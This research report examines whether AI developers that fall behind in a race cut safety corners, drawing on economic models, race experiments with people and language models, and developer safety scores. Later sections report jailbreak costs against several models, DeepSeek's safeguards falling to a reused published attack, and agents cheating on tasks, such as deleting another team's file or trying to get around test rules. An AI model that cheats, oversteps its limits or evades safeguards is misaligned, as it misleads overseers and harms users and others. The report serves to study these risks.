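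### When a follower gives up

Unlike these competitors, real ones pay to stay in the race. Economists began studying this cost in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which companies spend money on research and only the first to finish gets the patent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the idea of the discouraged follower to papers by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983 and by Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987.

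Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and research costs $5 million a month. The leader needs five more months to finish and the follower needs six. If progress is perfectly predictable and the leader keeps going, the follower will have spent $25 million when it loses, so it should quit now. The leader can then slow down, although it may have to speed up again if the follower returns. If the leader might get stuck, the follower has some reason to continue. But finishing would cost it $30 million, so it needs roughly a 30% chance of winning to break even.

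A discouraged follower has stopped racing, so it doesn't need to skip safety tests. A company slightly behind can still win by taking a risk, while a company far behind may have nothing to gain from it. This is a different reason to expect the pattern Ref and colleagues found in company records, where risk taking peaked at moderate shortfalls.

It is unclear how well this applies to AI. A company that comes second for a patent usually gets nothing, but an AI developer in fourth place can sell a cheaper model or specialize in one market. It may therefore give up on the frontier and still release new models for years. How carefully it tests them would then depend more on its customers and budget than on the race.

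*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the risk of a catastrophe doesn't discourage companies from racing if everyone would suffer equally. Suppose the first company to deploy a very powerful AI gains 100 if there is no disaster, and the other gets nothing. Whoever deploys it, there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each company loses 1,000. A company that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If it lets its rival go first, it can expect −200. It does better by deploying first, even though it expects to lose. Doubling the loss from a disaster changes the expected payoffs to −320 and −400, so the advantage of going first is still 80.

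The argument depends on the rival deploying anyway and being just as dangerous. If the rival were careful enough to reduce the risk to 10%, letting it go first would give a payoff of −100, which is better than −120. A follower that trusted the leader to be more careful would have a good reason to wait. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the prize with the losers. Either would make going first less attractive.

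### When the follower races and the leader waits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development to let safety research catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each company in the model chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger until the frontier passes the level that safety research has reached. After that, a disaster can end both companies' profits, and the risk generally grows with the gap. The risk depends only on the frontier, so the follower adds no danger until it catches up with the leader.

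Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium they call pacing, in which the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then pauses or slows down until the follower draws level. After that, if safety research isn't too far behind, the companies wait for it to catch up and then advance together at the speed of safety research.

The follower has two reasons to race. Its progress increases its own profits without adding to the danger. It also shortens the time the leader has to wait, which makes the leader more willing to slow down.

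Whether the leader does slow down depends on the hazard. If a company's own capability raises its profits at a rate of α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a rate of β, there are two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If a particular average of the hazard over the race is below 0.5, both companies race. If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever no longer is. Between the cutoffs, the companies may race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other.

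In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead of its rival. If the follower will slow down once it has caught up, the leader does better by slowing down now. If the follower will keep racing whatever happens, the leader races, because racing is worth 0.345 to it and slowing down is worth 0.340. The leader's decision to slow down depends on what the follower will do later, even though the follower's speed is harmless at the time.

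This conflicts with Tan's conclusion that a larger catastrophe doesn't slow the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both companies keep earning money after they slow down and each can see what the other does, whereas Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Amodei's proposal would therefore be more likely to work if several developers could be profitable near the frontier than if one of them expected to take the whole market.

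A leader that pauses completely also needs to know how long its lead will last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that a follower that relies on copying is less of a threat to a cautious leader than the size of the gap implies.

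Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose developers can hide a new model for four months, and they advance half as fast when they do safety research as when they race. A company that secretly races while its rival keeps to the agreed slower pace will be ahead by two months of full-speed work before the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could reduce the temptation to race secretly.

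Racing in this model means only moving fast. Neither company chooses how well to test its own AI, and safety research protects both equally. The model therefore can't describe a follower that matches the leader's capability with weaker safeguards. It also leaves out harm from AI below the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was behind the frontier when it turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Those attacks are much less serious than the disaster Fudenberg and Koh consider, but they show that a follower's AI can be dangerous before it catches up.

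### Races between identical companies

Other recent models concern the number of competitors rather than who is ahead. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a certain number of companies, each one races because the others will race anyway, even though it expects success to leave it worse off.

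In the model, giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at a certain number of companies. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the economists work, reports that extra resources can make companies safer when there are few of them. A company that credibly commits to moving slowly can persuade its rivals to slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by one company. In the paper's scenario, three identical labs each put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe at that speed is assumed to be 75%. If one lab almost stops this research, the others reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three slow down as much as the first, it falls to 6%. The lab that slows down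 alone falls behind because it is careful, which reverses the usual argument that being behind makes a developer careless.

Models of identical companies can't show whether followers are less careful, because all the companies make the same choice. Gan acknowledges that visible leads and differences between labs could change the results. But the payoffs in the model can also describe two unequal labs, although Gan doesn't use them this way. Each lab keeps some value, B, if it survives, and the winner gets an extra prize, P. If p is a lab's chance of winning, saving a month raises its expected payoff, through better odds alone, by:

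k × p(1 − p) × P / (pP + B)

Here k measures how much an early arrival helps. With two labs, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so saving a month raises each lab's chance of winning by the same amount. But the follower starts with a lower chance, so the increase is proportionally larger for it, and it will accept more danger to get it.

With Gan's baseline values (k = 0.075 per month and P = 3B), a lab nine months behind its only rival has about a one-in-three chance of winning. Each month it saves raises its expected payoff by 2.5%, compared with 1.7% for the leader. If the lab is three years behind, each month saved adds only 1.1%. The incentive to hurry is strongest for a lab that is moderately far behind, even though the model doesn't include desperation or fear of losing a job.

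### Comparing the predictions

All these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. They leave out aspiration levels, panic and managers' concern for their careers, so they show that a follower could have good reasons to cut corners even if none of these influenced it. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have begun to test whether people follow this logic.

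| Model | Main assumptions | What the one behind does | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, gap hidden | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Takes less care, but loses | Races in which every team is weak |
| Armstrong and colleagues, gap known | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Forces the leader to take less care if it is close | A leader with a small lead |
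| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck affects who wins | Takes less care than the leader, especially if the gap is small and known | Close, decisive races |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Countries can wait for safer technology | Gambles if it is close and enmity is high; otherwise waits | The follower, when enmity is high |
| Patent races | Racing costs money and only the winner earns | Gives up if it is too far behind | Not included |
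| Tan | Second place is worth almost nothing and everyone suffers a disaster | Races, because waiting gives no protection | Whoever deploys first |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Danger depends only on the frontier | Races until it catches up, if the companies are pacing | A leader that outruns safety research |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies divide resources between speed and safety | No separate prediction | Too many competitors |
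| Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Identical labs compete for a prize and share the danger | No separate prediction | Competition for the prize |

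## How do people and AI models behave when they are behind in a race experiment?

In an experiment that imitated an AI race, people who were behind took more risk in some situations and less in others. Their rival's last move predicted their choices better than their own position in the race did. Language models that played the same game reacted to being behind in different ways.

Professional athletes and fund managers, who compete for much higher stakes, tend to take more risk when they trail. But this tendency disappears among weightlifters far from the top, and racing drivers crash more when rivals close behind threaten their place.

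### A race for £2

Formal models can't show what people do in practice, so Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an experiment, published in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited players online and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company racing the other player's for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved the most steps when the game ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points in each round, and Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the rival did.

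The drawback of Unsafe was that a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in six of ten rounds had a 36% chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race never faced a setback.

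In a game of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. However, a player could beat a rival who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, and even in the 90% group, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

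### What players did when they fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their taste for risk made no clear difference.

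The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. That suggests a small enough penalty does encourage risk, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers hadn't planned. Such analyses are less reliable because searching data for patterns turns up some that are due to chance. The researchers used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how each step of lead over the rival changed the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next.

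After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (coefficient −0.296). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level with the rival would choose it 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% of the time when one step behind. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048) after adjusting for what each player did in the first round. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

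Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, however, were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. For them, the coefficient for a lead is 0.466 higher, at +0.170 instead of −0.296. Adding the published coefficients gives the effect of a lead in all four situations.

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Coefficient for each step of lead | Change in the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
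| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

The difference between the first and third rows is significant (p = 0.011), but the paper does not test whether the last three coefficients differ from zero.

Falling behind therefore seems to have encouraged risk mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so most rounds did not follow two Safe choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated one effect across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's title states that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

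The rival's last move predicted a player's next choice better than position did. For a player who was level and had chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 83% (p = 0.002). A player would have to be about two steps behind for position to have as large an effect, which takes four rounds of choosing Safe while the rival chooses Unsafe. In another statistical model, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others, both effects narrowly missed significance.

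Players might have been copying their rivals, retaliating against them, or acting out of fear of falling behind, since a player who chooses Safe while the rival chooses Unsafe loses half a step. If fear was the reason, losing ground affected players' choices more than being behind did.

Another experiment suggests that copying winners is part of the explanation. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of players followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Players took significantly less risk when the researchers stopped showing them what the winners had done, and when there were fewer contestants.

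### How risk taking creates leaders

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the AI race data and found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This gap follows from the rules, so it does not by itself show that leaders are more reckless. Everyone moves at least one step per round, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so a player who is one step ahead has chosen Unsafe exactly two more times than the rival.

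This makes the effect of position hard to measure. Some people choose Unsafe often whatever the score, and they tend to end up ahead, so leaders will look riskier than followers even if being ahead doesn't change anyone's choices. This may be why the estimated effect of falling behind became clearer when the analysis accounted for first-round choices, which partly reflect a player's habits.

The same problem could affect comparisons of AI developers. Suppose two developers are equally capable and one takes the lead by skipping a month of safety testing. A comparison at that point would show that the leader had been less careful, but its carelessness would have caused the lead rather than resulted from it.

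An experiment could avoid the problem by giving some players a head start at random. Their position would then not depend on their earlier choices, so any difference in how they played would be due to being ahead. Neither the human experiment nor the version with language models did this.

### When language models played

In a study reported in August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

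People also differed much more from one another than copies of the same model did. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people's games fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Some models responded more strongly to the penalty than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Because the two copies of Opus playing each other made the same choices, neither could fall far behind, so these games can't show how Opus would react to being far behind.

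The researchers also measured how much each of five facts helped to predict a player's next choice. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14%. For GPT-5-nano, the rival's last move accounted for 4% and the gap for 44%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people, with 51% for the rival's last move. Together, the five facts predicted human choices only slightly better than chance.

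Pham and colleagues then ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. In some races they also told the model how its company's executive felt about risk. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in each position. Players who tied for the lead count as leaders.

| Model and executive | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
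| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

With no description, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, but with a moderate or risk-seeking executive, it took more risk when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably happened because the copies that chose Unsafe most often had moved into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved nearly the same in every position.

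The description of the executive affected choices far more than position in the race did. Among the models that played with the full range of descriptions, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the players' positions only 22% of the time. A model that can't keep track of the positions can't respond sensibly to being behind. The seven models in the main comparison may well be better, but the researchers didn't test them on this.

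### Contests with visible rankings

Sports and finance provide evidence from professionals with much more to lose. Weightlifting is especially useful because athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. A heavier lift scores higher if it succeeds but is more likely to fail, so researchers can tell from the announced weight how much risk an athlete meant to take, whether or not the lift succeeded.

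Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Risk taking rose from first place to sixth and then declined. Lifters in sixth place announced attempts at least 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Simpler estimates put the difference at 0.7 to 0.9 kg, and risk taking still peaked at sixth place. Below 17th place, lifters took no more risk than the leader.

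The differences between neighboring ranks were largest between first and second place and between third and fourth. This fits the incentives, since a leader can't move up and only the top three win medals. Athletes far down the ranking have little chance of a medal even if they gamble. Ref and colleagues found a similar peak among companies with moderate shortfalls.

This study also better accounts for habitual risk takers, because it compares the same athlete at different points in a single competition. An athlete's best and worst ranks during a competition typically differed by about six places, so there was plenty of variation to study.

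When attempting the same weight, an athlete was at least 10% more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the pressure of leading made athletes perform worse. A leader can therefore choose the more cautious option and still make more mistakes.

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that mutual fund managers compete for investors' money, most of which goes to the year's best performers. A manager who is behind in June therefore has a reason to take more risk. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at midyear then increased the volatility of their returns more than funds that were winning.

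Later studies disagreed about this result. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, traced the disagreement to how researchers sorted the funds. Ranking funds by their returns in the first half of the year also partly sorts them by risk, and unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal by itself. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind took more risk.

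That seems to conflict with Kacperczyk and colleagues, who linked risk taking to trailing other funds in the same firm rather than trailing outside competitors. But a manager who is behind the whole market is often behind other managers at the same firm too, so some of the risk taking that Brown and colleagues observed might have come from rivalry inside firms.

Managers who are ahead may take more risk too. According to *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024), from the US Office of Financial Research, hedge funds that were behind at midyear accounted for most of the overall pattern of risk shifting, but the best performers also increased their volatility.

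Motor racing gives more reason to worry about leaders. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) studied crashes in NASCAR, the American stock car series, from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when more of the drivers ranked below them were close enough to take their place. The threat of losing their place had a larger effect than the chance to move up, and its effect was strongest when the rankings had been fairly stable. Drivers with similar rankings may also race closer together on the track, which would cause crashes even if nobody chose to take more risk, but that wouldn't explain why rivals below mattered more than rivals above.

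Biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting, gives more direct evidence of risk-taking than crashes do, because athletes choose how fast to ski before they shoot, and skiing faster makes them miss more targets. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off between speed and mistakes when it decides how long to test a model. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, found that biathletes skied faster before the last round of shooting when rivals were close, whether they were ahead or behind.

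These sports suggest that a close race encourages risk on both sides of the gap, as Emery-Xu and colleagues' formal model predicts.

### What small stakes and a private penalty leave out

Players in the AI race experiment could win only £2, and their bonus for the whole 20-minute session couldn't exceed £5. With so little to lose, some may have chosen Unsafe out of curiosity or boredom, which could help explain why players chose it as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also make losing the race more painful, so their overall effect on the results is unclear.

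A setback also hurt only the winner, who lost money. Managers of an AI developer might be more careful than the players because other people could get hurt, or less careful because their company would bear only part of the harm. The experiment can't show which is true. Fund managers are a closer comparison, since they gamble largely with other people's money.

Only winners faced a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe for the rest of the game and earn an extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. Some of the apparent risk taking by players who were behind may therefore not have been risky for them.

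Losing the race could even be an advantage. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that at a maximum risk of 90%, the best one was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player using this strategy would stay half a step behind, losing the prize but avoiding any chance of a setback.

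## Do AI developers that are behind score worse on safety?

On average, developers that are behind do score worse on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared the frontier in December 2026, score best in most comparisons, whether they grade companies' policies or test their models. Among the other developers, safety scores follow capability less closely. Google is close to the frontier, but one of its models did even worse than xAI's in a recent test of cheating, and a few open-weight models have done well.

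Low scores don't show that being behind makes a developer careless. Companies that trail the leaders also tend to be younger and to disclose less, and many of them are Chinese or release open weights. With only about ten companies to compare, it is hard to tell which of these differences explains the low scores.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders could judge how safely a developer works by at least seven signs.

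| Sign | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Whether testers have long enough to find problems before release | Faster tests take less time without being worse |
| Outside testing | Whether people from other organizations examine the model | The developer may pay the testers or limit their access |
| System card and its delay | Whether users learn about risks when the model comes out | A prompt and detailed card can describe weak tests |
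| Safety framework | What the developer has promised to do about dangerous abilities | The developer can rewrite it |
| Safety staff | How many people work on preventing harm | Job titles differ, and the staff may lack authority |
| Resistance to misuse | How well a model and its filters withstand people seeking dangerous help | Results cover only the attacks that testers try |
| Agents' conduct | Whether a model cheats or oversteps its instructions when it works alone | A model may behave differently outside the test |

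Testing time, outside testing, system cards, frameworks and staff numbers are evidence of safety effort, while resistance to misuse and how agents behave are closer to evidence of the results of that effort.

The best available safety scores are little use for judging whether developers that are behind cut corners to catch up. The clearest sign would be shorter testing, but developers don't have to announce when they finish training a model, so outsiders may not know how long testing lasted. The most detailed index of developers' safety has 37 indicators, and none of them measures testing time, the delay of system cards or the number of safety staff.

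### Grades for nine companies

That index is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It asked seven experts in AI research and governance to grade nine companies in six domains. The experts used evidence up to June 3 from public documents, news reports, test results and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey.

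The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score. An A counts as 4 and an F as 0.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
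| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | No |
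| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− | No |

The risk assessment category covers testing before release, including by outsiders. The current harms category covers results on safety benchmarks, protections such as watermarks, and the company's record of incidents. The existential safety category covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed people's abilities.

The top three companies average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75, and the gap appears in every domain. Differences lower in the ranking are much smaller. Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, and readers can't check whether the reviewers disagreed by more than that because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

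Even the highly ranked companies lacked some good safety practices. The reviewers found that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials to see whether its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But xAI's has no procedure for deciding what happens to a release when a model crosses a danger threshold, so the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's framework got a D for content and Anthropic's got a B−, a difference that would be missed by only counting which companies have a framework.

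Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It argued that businesses download its models and add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

Mistral is right about some of the indicators. One is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which a company can't do once people have downloaded the model. But most indicators don't depend on how a company releases its models. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy and still let anyone download its weights. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release open weights, and both scored higher than Mistral.

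### Attacking the models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested models' safeguards by attacking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it would cost someone using FAR.AI's tools to find a reusable way around each model's safeguards. A method counted only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

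The testers found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding a method that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one that worked for hacking alone cost $24. These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI expects that an expert could find many more weaknesses.

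FAR.AI also found that every weakness had a known defense that another developer was already using. Google and xAI therefore didn't need a scientific breakthrough to protect their models better, so they more likely lacked effort or time than knowledge. However, the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, so a company that started late couldn't match them in a few weeks.

DeepSeek did even worse in a separate test. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill could get past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested. An attack already published for the previous model worked without changes. This is better evidence of low effort than a poor score alone, because DeepSeek released the new model without fixing a publicly known weakness.

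### Agents that cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is trying to misuse them. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that makes the job look finished or that breaks a limit it should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

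Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
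| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could plausibly be close to Astra's or Gemini 4 Neon's, but not to Grok's.

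Low cheating rates are also weaker evidence of safety effort than strong safeguards are, because a developer has a commercial reason to prevent cheating even if it cares little about safety. Customers don't want an agent that pretends to finish its work. And the leaders' models do cheat in harder conditions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to get around the rules.

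Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. An outside group could repeat the tests to check whether this affects the results.

### Google's uneven record

Google should be the best test of whether being slightly behind affects safety, because it is the nearest follower and has plenty of money. But its results depend heavily on which model and which danger the testers choose. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found that safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro were far weaker than those on the two leaders' models.

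Google's highest and lowest scores in Gray Swan's cheating test are 55 percentage points apart, a larger gap than the one between Gemini 4 Neon and xAI's Grok 4.7. Google would look like a fairly careful follower if Gray Swan had tested only Neon, and like the least careful developer if it had tested only Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper ones, so Google may have put less work into making this one behave well, but the test can't show whether it did.

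Google's ranking also varies with the type of danger. Its newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Neon did worse than OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, against people seeking help with weapons. Its safeguards failed in 5.7% of single attempts involving chemical weapons, compared with 1.4% for Astra, and in 6.2% of those involving biological weapons, compared with 2.9%.

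The research on performance shortfalls suggested that a rich company slightly behind the leaders would be the most likely to take risks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's weak safeguards fit that prediction, but Google's strong defense against prompt injection doesn't. This may be because prompt injection harms the customer using the agent, while weapons harm other people. Google would then have a stronger commercial reason to prevent prompt injection, whether or not it was behind.

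### How strong is the link with capability?

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from 1, when they are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The usual formula, from the psychologist Charles Spearman, is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of developers. A developer that ranks third in capability and fifth in safety has a difference of 2 and a squared difference of 4. With nine developers, n × (n² − 1) is 720.

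With nine developers, the correlation has to reach about 0.70, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce one that strong no more than 5% of the time. With five developers, the correlation has to be perfect. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative, so the chance of getting one by luck is 1.7%. If two neighboring companies trade places, the correlation is still 0.9, but the chance of a result at least that strong rises to 8.3%. FAR.AI tested only four developers' models, too few for even a perfect correlation to be significant.

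Capability indexes disagree about the order of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so the table below uses four possible orders for June 2026. In three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank first, second and third in capability, as they do in safety. In the other, xAI is third and Google is fourth. That order is plausible because xAI's newest model did very well on another company's performance tests in August.

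| Assumed capability order | Sum of squared differences | Correlation with safety score |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the safety order | 0 | 1.00 |
| xAI third, with Google, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba each one place lower | 20 | 0.83 |
| Top three the same, other six in random order (average) | 35 | 0.71 |
| Top three the same, other six reversed | 70 | 0.42 |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that the correlation would average 0.71, just above the level needed for significance, even if capability had nothing to do with safety among the six companies further back. A significant result could therefore come almost entirely from the gap between the top three and everyone else. If safety and capability were unrelated, there would be only a 1 in 84 chance of the same three companies leading both rankings. But something else those three have in common could explain their safety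 scores as well as capability does.

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) scores individual models on security and performance. Its August list shows the ten models with the best scores on one of its security measures. Among those ten, the rank correlation between security and performance, calculated from the list, is −0.39. The more capable models tended to be slightly less secure, but with only ten models the correlation would have to be about −0.65 to be statistically significant.

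This may not contradict the Future of Life Institute's results, though it seems to, because a leading developer's weaker models can also be well protected. OpenAI and Anthropic made the six most secure models on the list, and several of those are small and only modestly capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini came first in security and ninth in performance. A model's safety therefore seems to depend more on who made it than on how capable it is. However, the list includes only models that scored well on security, and a wider one might give a different correlation.

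In June, F5 Labs (2026) concluded that capability no longer predicted security across its whole leaderboard. In July, the latest flagship models had average performance scores of roughly 38% to 53%, while their scores on F5's main security index ranged from 16.25 for xAI's Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (F5 Labs, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 in performance but scored only 46.58 for security.

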